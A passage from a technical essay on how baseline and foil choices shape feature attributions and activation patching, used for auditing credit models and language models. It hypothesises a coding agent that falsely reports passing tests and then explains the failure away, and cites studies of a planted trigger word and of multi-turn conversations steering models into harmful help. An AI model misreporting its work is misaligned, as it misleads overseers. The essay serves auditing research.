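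For a system that adds up points, each shortfall equals the magnitude of the score that Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value would give that factor with the group's average as the baseline. The commentary therefore approves two reference distributions, though it doesn't use the term. With only two factors, the lender would probably disclose both. But real systems have many more, and the CFPB advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of group can determine which factors the lender discloses.

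The lender makes this choice, and the comment doesn't require it to name the group. Merrick and Taly would give the choice to the applicant, who presumably wants to know why the lender said no rather than yes. That favours the first method. The average of all applicants includes people who were turned down, so it is better suited to explaining why somebody scored lower than usual.

Even so, "rather than yes" does not specify which accepted applicants to use for comparison. The grading example uses the next grade up, which corresponds to applicants who were only just accepted. But Merrick and Taly's own loan study compared the borrower with everyone who was accepted, including people far from the threshold. Someone who wants to know how they narrowly missed out needs the narrower group, while the full group is more suitable for someone who wants to know how they differ from the lender's usual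 customers.

### Choosing the question to get the answer

Letting the asker set the baseline worries people who prefer a fixed convention, because a bank that would rather not discuss income can ask a question to which the answer is savings. The bank can do this without lying or making a mistake, and it can even publish its baseline.

One reply is that the asker should state the question before seeing any scores. Higgs and colleagues recommend defining the question first, then choosing a method to suit it, and reporting the baseline with the results. This prevents the crudest cherry-picking, in which an analyst tries twenty baselines and keeps the best. It also rules out some baselines. For example, if the question is why the bank rejected an applicant rather than approving them, the baseline can't be another rejected applicant. The question should also define the comparison group by a rule,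 such as everyone who passed by less than a point, so that neither the reviewer nor the lawyer can pick one convenient person.

But a lender that has processed thousands of applications can guess which question will suit it without calculating anything, so stating the question early is a much weaker safeguard against someone who already knows the data.

Reporting several baselines separately helps more with this. Averaging the reviewer's and the lawyer's baselines would be a mistake, because it gives −1 for income and 0 for savings, which makes savings look irrelevant. Separate comparisons would show that the applicant earned too little compared with the typical successful applicant, and had saved too little compared with a neighbour on the same income. Both statements are true, and the applicant can use either.

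Using several baselines can also show which conclusions don't depend on the choice of baseline. In the Lending Club study, recently opened accounts had the largest score against all applicants, against accepted applicants, and against each of the five groups. Another feature scored higher only when every possible value had equal weight, which fills the comparison with unlikely borrowers. A lender could hardly have avoided mentioning recently opened accounts by choosing a different set of real applications. The sign of the debt-to-income ratio's score, however, depends on the group, so any claim about it needs to name the comparison group.

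The remaining reply is to show the spread of scores across single baselines. Anyone who sees that the hour scored +140 against one group and −247 against another will not believe that time of day is irrelevant to bicycle rentals, whatever the average is. But a spread covers only the baselines somebody included, and in the hiring example, a spread over past applicants would still leave out the woman who lifts well.

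## The view that attributions cannot settle an audit, whatever the baseline

Auditors often have simple questions, such as whether the model's output for an applicant would go up if their income were slightly higher, or whether a watermark in the corner of an X-ray affects the model's output. Proponents of the views so far disagree about which baseline to use, but all expect some baseline to give useful scores. Sceptics argue that attributions can't reliably answer these questions whatever the baseline, and that the auditor would do better to change the input and run the model again.

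### Scores no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved the main result supporting this view in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that satisfies both completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means only that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

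When a model depends on only one feature, completeness gives that feature the whole difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output at the baseline, so the model's outputs at other points don't affect the score. Suppose four models use only income, the applicant's income is 3, and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output | At the baseline | At the applicant | Score for income | Effect of a small raise |
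|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | income | 0 | 3 | 3 | output rises |
| B | 2 × income up to an income of 2, then 6 − income | 0 | 3 | 3 | output falls |
| C | 1.5 × income up to an income of 2, then 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | no effect |
| D | 3 − income/2 up to an income of 2, then income | 3 | 3 | 0 | output rises |

An auditor who sees a score of 3 can't tell whether a raise would help, hurt or do nothing. Model D's score of 0 is worse, because an auditor could take it to mean that income doesn't matter, although models A and D are identical for every income above 2.

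The theorem generalizes this example under two assumptions. The baseline, or at least part of the reference distribution, must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the auditor is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that a model's behaviour in the neighbourhood barely constrains its behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and neural networks of reasonable size can represent them. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour in the neighbourhood and any attribution score, some model in the class has both.

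Suppose the auditor must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "a raise helps" and "a raise hurts", from the scores alone. Under each hypothesis, the auditor has some chance of being right about the least favourable model. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, so by this measure the auditor can't do better than a coin flip.

The result concerns the least favourable model. Nobody trains a model to bend in exactly the place that would fool an auditor, so attributions might still work on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers. One is a calculation for a very simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a person at x = 1 and a suitable reference distribution, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the model's slope between a quarter and a half of the time.

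They also answer with an experiment, in which they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one on credit approvals) and three of images. They then varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. For Integrated Gradients they tried a baseline of zeros, which was the average case after rescaling, and a baseline with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally did better, but both were often close to guessing. They conclude that without a lot of extra knowledge about the data and the model, there is "no way to know in advance" which baseline suits the task.

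The plain gradient did better than either method on some of the tables, though nothing did well on images. On model C, the gradient is zero for a high earner on the flat part of the curve. That is the right answer for anyone asking what a small raise would do, even though zero gradients of this kind are a common argument for Integrated Gradients.

These mistakes can have consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Model D shows why that doesn't follow. (The theorem itself needs features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't directly cover a check on a two-valued feature such as sex.)

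Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times instead of relying on attributions. If the output can't change faster than the input, n random trials of a single feature will detect an output change of size ε within a distance δ with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ. For example, five trials will detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature at least 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows very quickly when features have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate that a 90% success rate requires about 20,000 trials.

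Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns what an auditor may infer from scores, not the scores themselves. Sarpong and Commey instead summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does establish a result of that kind, with a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

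### Shapley values and what people want to know

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had already argued that Shapley values suit few of the purposes people have for explanations. One purpose is to find out how to get a better result. Suppose a model computes 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 in the population with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0 and a person at x = 1 gets 2, so x receives an attribution of +2. An output of 2 is the highest the model can give, so any change to x would lower it, but the person might conclude from the positive attribution that a higher x would be even better.

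Merrick and Taly would presumably choose a different baseline, such as someone who got the desired result. Kumar and colleagues think this isn't enough, because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order of switching features, while a person who changes one feature gets only the effect of that change. Suppose a model multiplies income by savings, and compare an applicant at (1, 1) with a successful one at (3, 3). The outputs are 1 and 9, and each feature's Shapley value is −4. But if the applicant raises only income to 3, the output rises to 3, a gain of 2 rather than 4.

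They also doubt that SHAP's foil, the average output, is sensible, because the model may not return that value for any case. The model that hires all men returns only 0 or 1, but its average output is 0.9.

Their example of a duplicated column should worry anyone auditing for discrimination. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when two rare and unrelated conditions, A and B, both hold. In a case where both hold, conditional sampling gives each a score of about 1/2. Now add a column C that always copies B. The outputs for real cases don't change, but the scores become about 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If B is a protected characteristic and C is an innocent-looking proxy for it, including C cuts B's share of the credit from about half to about a sixth.

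Kumar and colleagues also collect some evidence about users. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent and still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In another, managers decided that a model was useful because the features with high weights matched their intuitions. These findings concern how people interpret the scores rather than how the scores are calculated, but they are relevant to audits because people have to interpret audit reports too.

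### The logical definition of relevance

Another group of critics argues from logic. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) continued the argument in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed.

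One of their examples has two features, each 0 or 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. With equal weight on all four inputs, SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 0.25, which looks backwards.

Averaging over different baselines explains part of this. Feature 1 scores −0.5 from the baseline (0, 1) and +0.5 from (0, 0), so its scores cancel in the average. The hour in the bicycle study had the same problem, and reporting the comparisons separately would fix it. But the baseline (0, 0) on its own also gives feature 2 a score of 1, twice that of feature 1. This score comes from the composite input (0, 1), where switching feature 2 on raises the output by 2. Feature 2 therefore matters when one starts from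 the baseline but not when one starts from the actual input.

Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on what the scores were supposed to measure. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) restates the result more mildly than its title suggests: for some classifiers, two formal definitions of importance are uncorrelated. That alone doesn't show which definition an auditor should want. If the auditor wants to know whether feature 2 could change this applicant's result on its own, the logical definition is clearly better.

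Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, consider scores from single baselines inadequate too. Their replacement keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They found essentially no correlation between the new rankings and SHAP's on standard tabular data and images of handwritten digits.

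The new scores have no x' in them, but they still have a comparison class, which is every combination of values that the features can take, including never-married husbands. In the forest fire example, they give oxygen and lightning 1/2 each because neither is sufficient alone, so they can't express what the rangers mean. They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore check sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, which somebody has to choose.

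### Deletion tests

All of this would matter less if a test could identify the correct baseline. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two methods is correct is usually badly posed. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The medical baseline study relied on doctors' outlines, but a deletion test is more common. It removes the highest-scoring features and measures how far the output falls, which should be a long way if the model relies on those features.

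But the tester must replace the deleted feature with something, and that replacement is itself a baseline. In the two-pixel model b(1 − m), the replacement color determines which baseline scores better. For a black mark on a white background, all the credit went to the background under the black baseline and to the mark under the white one. If the tester deletes pixels by painting them black, deleting the background takes the output from 1 to 0, while deleting the mark changes nothing because it was already black. The test then favors the black baseline. If the tester paints pixels white, the test favors the white baseline by the same margin. A milder case appears in the work of Sturmfels and colleagues, whose blurred baseline did well on the test that deleted pixels by blurring.

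The circularity is only partial. A method can fail a deletion test that uses its own baseline, for instance because it handles interactions between features badly. Auditors can therefore use the test to compare two methods that share a baseline, but not to decide which baseline the methods should share.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found a second difficulty with small language models of the BERT family. Suppose such a model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and a word is then deleted by replacing it with a special mask token. Every deletion test depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in training. That output reflects the random numbers the model started from more than anything it learned.

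One study removed words at random in five ways and measured accuracy each time. The method made a big difference. On film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the mask token. Filling the gaps with another model's guesses regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method's, though it might seem the most natural approach.

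Their solution is to include inputs with missing words in the training data. Models trained this way lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on normal inputs, and the differences between replacements almost disappeared. But the deletion scores changed a great deal. On one dataset, a measure of how far confidence falls when important words are removed dropped by 24 points for the same search method, which means much of the original score had come from how unusual the damaged inputs were.

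Retraining doesn't help much with an audit of a model that is already in use, because it produces a different model. Hase and colleagues concede that, for a given model, replacing the words is undoubtedly what made its confidence fall. That result is true of that model and that replacement, but it is doubtful whether it shows that the model relies on these words.

A method can also score well on deletion tests by optimizing for them directly. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 34 on the same measure, while a search that tried random sets of words and kept the best one scored 87.

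### Answer keys and dead fish

Even a benchmark with known answers can depend on a choice of baseline. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built *XAI-Units*, which pairs artificial data with hand-built networks. They compute the correct scores by setting features to a reference value, usually zero, and recording the change in output. A method that uses another baseline can therefore score lower because it measures a different contrast. They provide no correct scores for general logical formulas because they found it too hard to define a baseline.

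In one test by Lee and colleagues, the weight on a number depends on a category, as when salary counts for more with older clients. If the weight is 1 for young clients and 3 for old ones, an old client with a salary of 1 gets an output of 3. For the answer key, they set salary to zero first and then age to young, which attributes 3 to salary and 0 to age. The Shapley value from the same baseline averages both orders and attributes 2 to salary and 1 to age. Both attributions add up to 3. The Shapley value counts as wrong because Lee and colleagues picked an order, so here even agreement on the baseline doesn't settle the correct answer.

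*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) raises the more basic worry that interpretability methods can find seemingly meaningful patterns in a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues did much the same with a BERT model whose weights were random. When they fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its internal activity correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple classifier trained on that activity could also predict this to some extent.

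Neither of these analyses is a feature attribution, but Méloux and colleagues also cite work from 2018 in which gradient-based methods still produced plausible-looking maps after the researchers randomized the network. Completeness does not rule this out, since Integrated Gradients satisfies it on a random network too.

They first suggest repeating every analysis on a randomized copy of the network and keeping only the findings that stand out from the results on that copy. They call this "a very low bar". The test catches findings that don't depend on training, but attributions from a black baseline and a white one could both pass it while giving opposite scores. The deeper problem, they argue, is that researchers ask questions that many incompatible explanations answer equally well. They think finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem once someone has specified which questions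 it must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors.

### What an auditor can still use

Defenders of attribution can build on that last point, because the baseline is part of the question an attribution is meant to answer. For models A, B and C, the score of 3 correctly explains why the output is 3 rather than 0 when income is 3 rather than 0, but it was never meant to show what a small raise would do. An auditor interested in small changes can move the baseline close to the applicant, where the theorem no longer applies. From a baseline income of 2.9, the scores are 0.1 for A, −0.1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D, and all four are correct.

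A sceptic can reasonably reply that an auditor could get the indisputable parts of an attribution without it. When only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, its score is the difference between the two outputs, which anyone can get by running the model twice. When several features differ, their scores still add up to that difference, but how it is divided among them is open to dispute, because it depends on a sharing rule and on composite inputs that mix values from the input and the baseline.

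Beyond this, attributions can offer speed. Testing each word of a 1,000-word prompt separately takes 1,000 runs, and testing every pair takes nearly half a million. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated Integrated Gradients in 20 steps, which doesn't grow with the number of features. Kumar and colleagues, who are otherwise harshly critical, allow that Shapley values might help inform an investigation, as long as the answer comes from something else.

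Researchers can check whether the hints are any good, without choosing a baseline very carefully, by planting a mechanism in a model. Lee and colleagues trained a small Llama model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Almost any replacement for that word removes the trigger, so there is little doubt that the word should get the credit. They used blank text as the baseline and measured roughly what share of the positive attribution fell on the trigger. They trained the habit gently in one version of the model, and so hard in the other that its score on a school mathematics test fell from about 50% to 8%.

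| Method | Gentle training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece of text at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value (sampled) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The crudest method came first in both columns, and the fastest, Integrated Gradients, came last. Lee and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients did poorly because its straight-line path passes through points between words that correspond to no text. The gentle version is probably closer to a model that an auditor would meet, and in that version no method put more than 8% on the trigger. The test used one planted word in a very small model, so it is not much evidence about prompts in general, but it is still a real check on the methods.

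When an auditor uses scores only to pick experiments, a wrongly low score does more harm than a wrongly high one. The auditor will discover a wrongly high score in the next run of the model, but nobody tests a feature that wrongly scores zero, like income in model D. Some of the runs should therefore go to features with low scores.

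## Choosing the alternative output and the replacement activation in language models

The "Bumfuzzle" test was easy in one respect, because the planted reply was a single character. A language model usually writes a long string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it picks each one from a vocabulary that can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Before computing any scores, an auditor has to decide which output to attribute and what to compare it with. An auditor who looks inside the model then has to choose another baseline, because testing an internal value means replacing it with a different one.

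### One token rather than another

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The simplest attribution explains the logit of the token the model chose. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, objected that this lumps together the evidence for many different decisions. In their example, the model GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods tend to give most of the credit to "from", which helps to rule out "bark" and "barked" but suits "crying" and "walking" equally well. Yin and Neubig proposed choosing a foil token and attributing the difference between the two logits instead:

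Δ = ℓ(target) − ℓ(foil)

Suppose a simple model adds up a contribution from each word, measured from a baseline in which every word is blank. Words missing from this table contribute nothing.

| Word | barking | crying | walking | barking − crying | barking − walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

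"From" has the highest score for "barking" alone, but it cancels in both differences, as savings did when the loan model chose between approving an application and referring it. "Dog" explains why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" explains why it wrote "barking" rather than "walking". For both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, the scores for a difference between two outputs are one output's scores minus the other's, so shared evidence also cancels in a real model.

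The difference is also preferable mathematically, because it is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. When Δ is 1, the target is about 2.7 times as probable as the foil. Adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so the level of one logit means nothing by itself. If the score used only the logit for "barking", a word that raised all the logits by 10 would get a large score without making "barking" any more likely.

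Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". In each pair, grammar determines which earlier word should decide the choice. In this example, it is "teenagers". On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally picked out that word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further back. However, these pairs are close to ideal for the method because a single grammatical rule separates the target from the foil.

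The foil token sets only the effect side of the contrast. One of Yin and Neubig's methods measures a word's contribution by setting its embedding to zero, so the cause side is still the empty input, and the difficulties of using an empty input remain.

### Failures that turn on a single token

In a grammar test, the foil comes with the sentence, but when a model gets a long task wrong, somebody has to find one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to do this for hundreds of failures on standard benchmarks. Four large models each proposed the first token at which an answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two of the models agreed. The researchers then looked for a better token among the failing model's ten most likely choices at that point, then among those of a larger model from the same family. If neither list had one, a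 person supplied it. They kept a substitute only if putting it in place of the wrong token led to a correct answer, and they dropped pairs with a logit difference of 1 or less.

The failures came from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, except on GAIA2, where they came from the larger Qwen3-4B and the inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pair | No substitute led to a correct answer |
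|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The last column is approximate because the breakdown of exclusions does not quite match the overall shares. On EvalPlus, a further 43.3% of failures were excluded because nobody could identify the wrong token.

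For the usable pairs, Tan and colleagues used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the logit difference back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. On every benchmark except MATH, the input token scores were enough to reveal a fault in most cases. The most common fault was giving too little weight to a relevant word. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and forbade commas. The model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it did in Qwen3-4B, but in Qwen3-0.6B it did not.

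Many of the MATH failures stayed unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the hidden layers. In one, the model had worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and an attribution map of the prompt can't show how the model did that multiplication.

Some evidence suggests that the scores identify tokens that matter. In each of 60 cases, masking the highest-scoring tokens (1.7 on average) made the model change its wrong choice, though not necessarily to the right one. The diagnoses of "too little weight" are less certain because they depend on a person's view of what the model should have attended to. Before two annotators discussed their criteria, they agreed on the type of fault in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, they agreed on 83% of a set from EvalPlus.

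Tan and colleagues also tried three other foil tokens in each of 12 cases. On average, about 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. This is reassuring for an auditor choosing among several reasonable foils, but 12 cases is a small sample.

The excluded cases matter more. About four in five failures were excluded before attribution, and the remaining ones are unusual because people could identify where the answer went wrong and changing one token was enough to correct it. A result such as "most instruction-following failures had a visible cause" therefore applies to only about a fifth of the failures on IFEval. In the excluded failures, the model may have lacked the skill to answer correctly, or it may have returned to the same mistake a sentence later.

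Deception probably falls into the excluded group. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed, and an auditor changes "passed" to "failed". If the agent has a reason to hide the problem, its next sentence may explain the failure away. An attribution for "passed" rather than "failed" would then explain the choice of word but not the deception.

### What to put in place of an internal value

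As a language model reads a prompt, each of its components produces numbers called activations. Activation patching tests a component by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift in this context.

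Copying in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Paris". The two tests can disagree. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) measures the first kind of effect as a share of the gap between the two runs:

(ℓ_patched − ℓ_Colosseum) / (ℓ_Eiffel − ℓ_Colosseum)

Each ℓ is the logit for "Paris". The denominator depends on the second prompt, so changing that prompt changes the measurement. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* makes the stronger claim that this prompt "essentially defines the task".

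Ablation replaces a component's activation with another value, which need not come from a second prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the main choices, each of which suits a different question.

| Replacement | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Zero | What would happen if this component added nothing? |
| Its average over a set of prompts | What does its value here add to its usual value? |
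| Its value on a matched prompt | How much of the difference between the two prompts passes through it? |
| The constant that harms the model least | How well can the model do without information from this component? |

The first three replacement activations correspond to the empty, normal and question-based baselines for inputs. The objection to a zero baseline also applies here, since Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

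Suppose one component raises the logit of every city name when a sentence says that a landmark "is in" somewhere. The value it adds directly to the "Paris" logit is 5 on both the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts and averages 1 over ordinary text. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, replacing this value with zero lowers the "Paris" logit by 5, replacing it with the average lowers the logit by 4, and replacing it with the value from the Colosseum prompt leaves the logit unchanged. If the auditor instead measures the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit, none of the three replacements has any effect, because the component raises both logits equally. The choice of foil token and the choice of replacement can each hide a component that the model needs in order to answer at all.

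### When the replacement changes what looks important

The effect is largest when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. They call such a set a circuit if it can do a task on its own. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by filling in the rest of the model with activations from a matched prompt. With average activations instead, two circuits for a task about code documentation, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The first two circuits are not complete mechanisms, since they work only when the rest of the model has activations from a prompt close to the original.

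Replacing one component at a time can also give unstable results. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in GPT-2, which take over when others stop working. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking components by the damage from removing each one alone scored 0.603 when the replacement values were zeros, 0.691 when they were drawn from other prompts, and 0.753 when they were averages. Accounting for the effects of removing components together improved the ranking more than changing the replacement did, with scores between 0.941 and 0.974 under every replacement tested.

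Other results suggest that the choice of replacement often matters little. Li and Subramani removed circuits from five models on six tasks, replacing the activations once with zeros and once with averages, and the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same component ranked first whether the replacement was zero, an average or a matched value, although the effect sizes differed.

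Li and Subramani changed the replacement only when testing the circuits, so their result doesn't show how it affects the search for circuits. They found the circuits with two methods that compare matched prompts, one of which is a version of Integrated Gradients with the altered prompt as its baseline. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The search method therefore made a much larger difference here than the choice between zeros and averages. Taken together, all these results may mean that the replacement matters more when a researcher replaces nearly all of the model than when they remove a small part of it. *Circuit Condensation* also suggests this.

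Patching and ablation can give opposite results for the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any one of several components flips the model's decision, but ablating any one of them in the model's weights does not. To see how this can happen, suppose a model answers yes when *a* + *b* is positive, with *a* = *b* = 1 on the prompt under study and *a* = *b* = −2 on the matched prompt. Setting *a* to zero leaves a total of 1, so the answer is still yes and *a* looks dispensable. Setting *a* to −2 makes the total −1, so the answer flips and *a* looks decisive.

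A patched run resembles a composite input because it mixes the internal states of two prompts. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), many kinds of intervention produce activations that are unusual for the model, and these can switch on pathways that are otherwise dormant. The auditor might then find a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component's patching effect also includes its interactions with other components, and that this part grows with the distance between the original and replacement activations. This favours prompts that differ as little as possible while still differing in what the auditor cares about.

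### A foil for a long answer

Matched prompts and foil tokens work best when the answer is one word. A deceptive report can run to several paragraphs in which every sentence is individually harmless, or even true. One natural extension is to compare the whole report with an honest one. A language model's log-probability for a complete answer y, given a prompt x, is the sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

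The auditor could then attribute the log-probability of the deceptive report minus that of the honest report. But a lie can be worded in many ways. Suppose an agent lies about its tests in 60% of runs, using each of three wordings in 20% of runs, and tells the truth in a single wording in the other 40%. Comparing one lie with the honest answer gives log(0.2/0.4), or about −0.7, which makes the agent look more likely to tell the truth than to lie. The right foil is the whole class of honest answers. The quantity to explain is then how often the agent's answers fall outside that class, which someone has to measure by judging each answer.

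Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid having to choose a second answer by keeping the model's response fixed and comparing its next-token probabilities at every position under two prompts. The contrast is then entirely in the cause, which is the prompt. In their study, the model reads a person's account of a moral conflict and decides whether the author was in the wrong. One version of the prompt adds, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

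The added sentence lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models' responses seldom mentioned the suggestion. A keyword search with manual checking of 500 responses from each model found mentions in 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

To locate the influence, Im and colleagues trained a small module to edit the activations under one prompt until the predictions resembled those under the other. They then used Integrated Gradients to divide the improvement among the edits at each position, with zero edits as the baseline. Zero is a good baseline here because it clearly corresponds to the unedited model. The scores' median correlation with the effect of removing individual edits was 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek.

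The high scores fell mostly on the wording of the question and on spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than on words that carried the argument. Patching the original models at those positions closed 16.2% of the gap between the two prompts in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. That was several times more than patching the same number of random positions, but it left more than four fifths of the influence unexplained. Holding the response fixed probably also hides some of the influence, because once a response has stated a verdict, the model is likely to keep defending it under either prompt. The study also covers only one kind of suggestion, and yielding to a user's opinion is at most a milder behavior related to deception.

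### Evidence spread across a conversation

The cause of a bad answer may lie many messages earlier. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) studied conversations in which a user leads a model step by step into helping with something harmful. They replaced a message, or part of one, with neutral text and replayed the conversation with the user's other messages unchanged. If a judge model's rating of how unsafe the outcome was fell by at least 0.40, they counted the replaced text as strong evidence. The output being explained is a judgment of the model's behaviour, which suits long answers better than any single token does.

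They also paired harmful conversations with benign twins that had the same setting and much of the same vocabulary but worked toward a safe goal. The twins make it harder for a method to succeed just by highlighting alarming words.

The researchers used these data to train a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to locate the evidence. They compared it with asking the model that had misbehaved, or a safety judge, to point to the evidence. The F1 score combines the share of the right messages that a method finds with the share of its choices that are right.

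| Method | F1 for messages | Evidence reported where none was labelled |
|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6% | 28.7% |
| The model that misbehaved | 35.6% | 99.3% |
| Safety judge | 39.5% | 94.7% |

In the second column, the model nearly always offered an explanation even when there was nothing to find, which should worry anyone who plans to ask a model why it did something. MTAG-Probe also wrongly reported evidence in 42.2% of a set of harmless conversations chosen because they sound dangerous, slightly worse than the 37.1% for a simple list of risky words.

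When the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest were deleted and the model answered again, 84.3% of unsafe final responses became safe. Two judges gave the same percentage but disagreed about how many of the 182 test conversations were still unsafe when replayed without deletions. One counted 99 and the other 51, so the choice of judge becomes part of the contrast when the outcome is a judgment.

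As with the single-token failures, the evidence in many conversations could not be traced to a particular passage. Of 1,217 harmful conversations in the main dataset, 579 contained no passage whose replacement lowered the unsafe rating enough to count as evidence. Some of these may not have been harmful, since both human annotators confirmed an unsafe outcome in only 41.9% of the ones they checked, compared with 84.2% where a replacement had produced strong evidence. In others, the harmful intent may have been spread over several messages, so that replacing any one of them made little difference.

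Subramanian and colleagues attribute evidence only to what the user wrote, which is reasonable when the user is the attacker. In a case of suspected deception, the most important passage might instead be a tool result or the model's own earlier output, such as a false claim that it later has to maintain. Their method cannot score either of these.

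## Which comparisons separate deception from confusion

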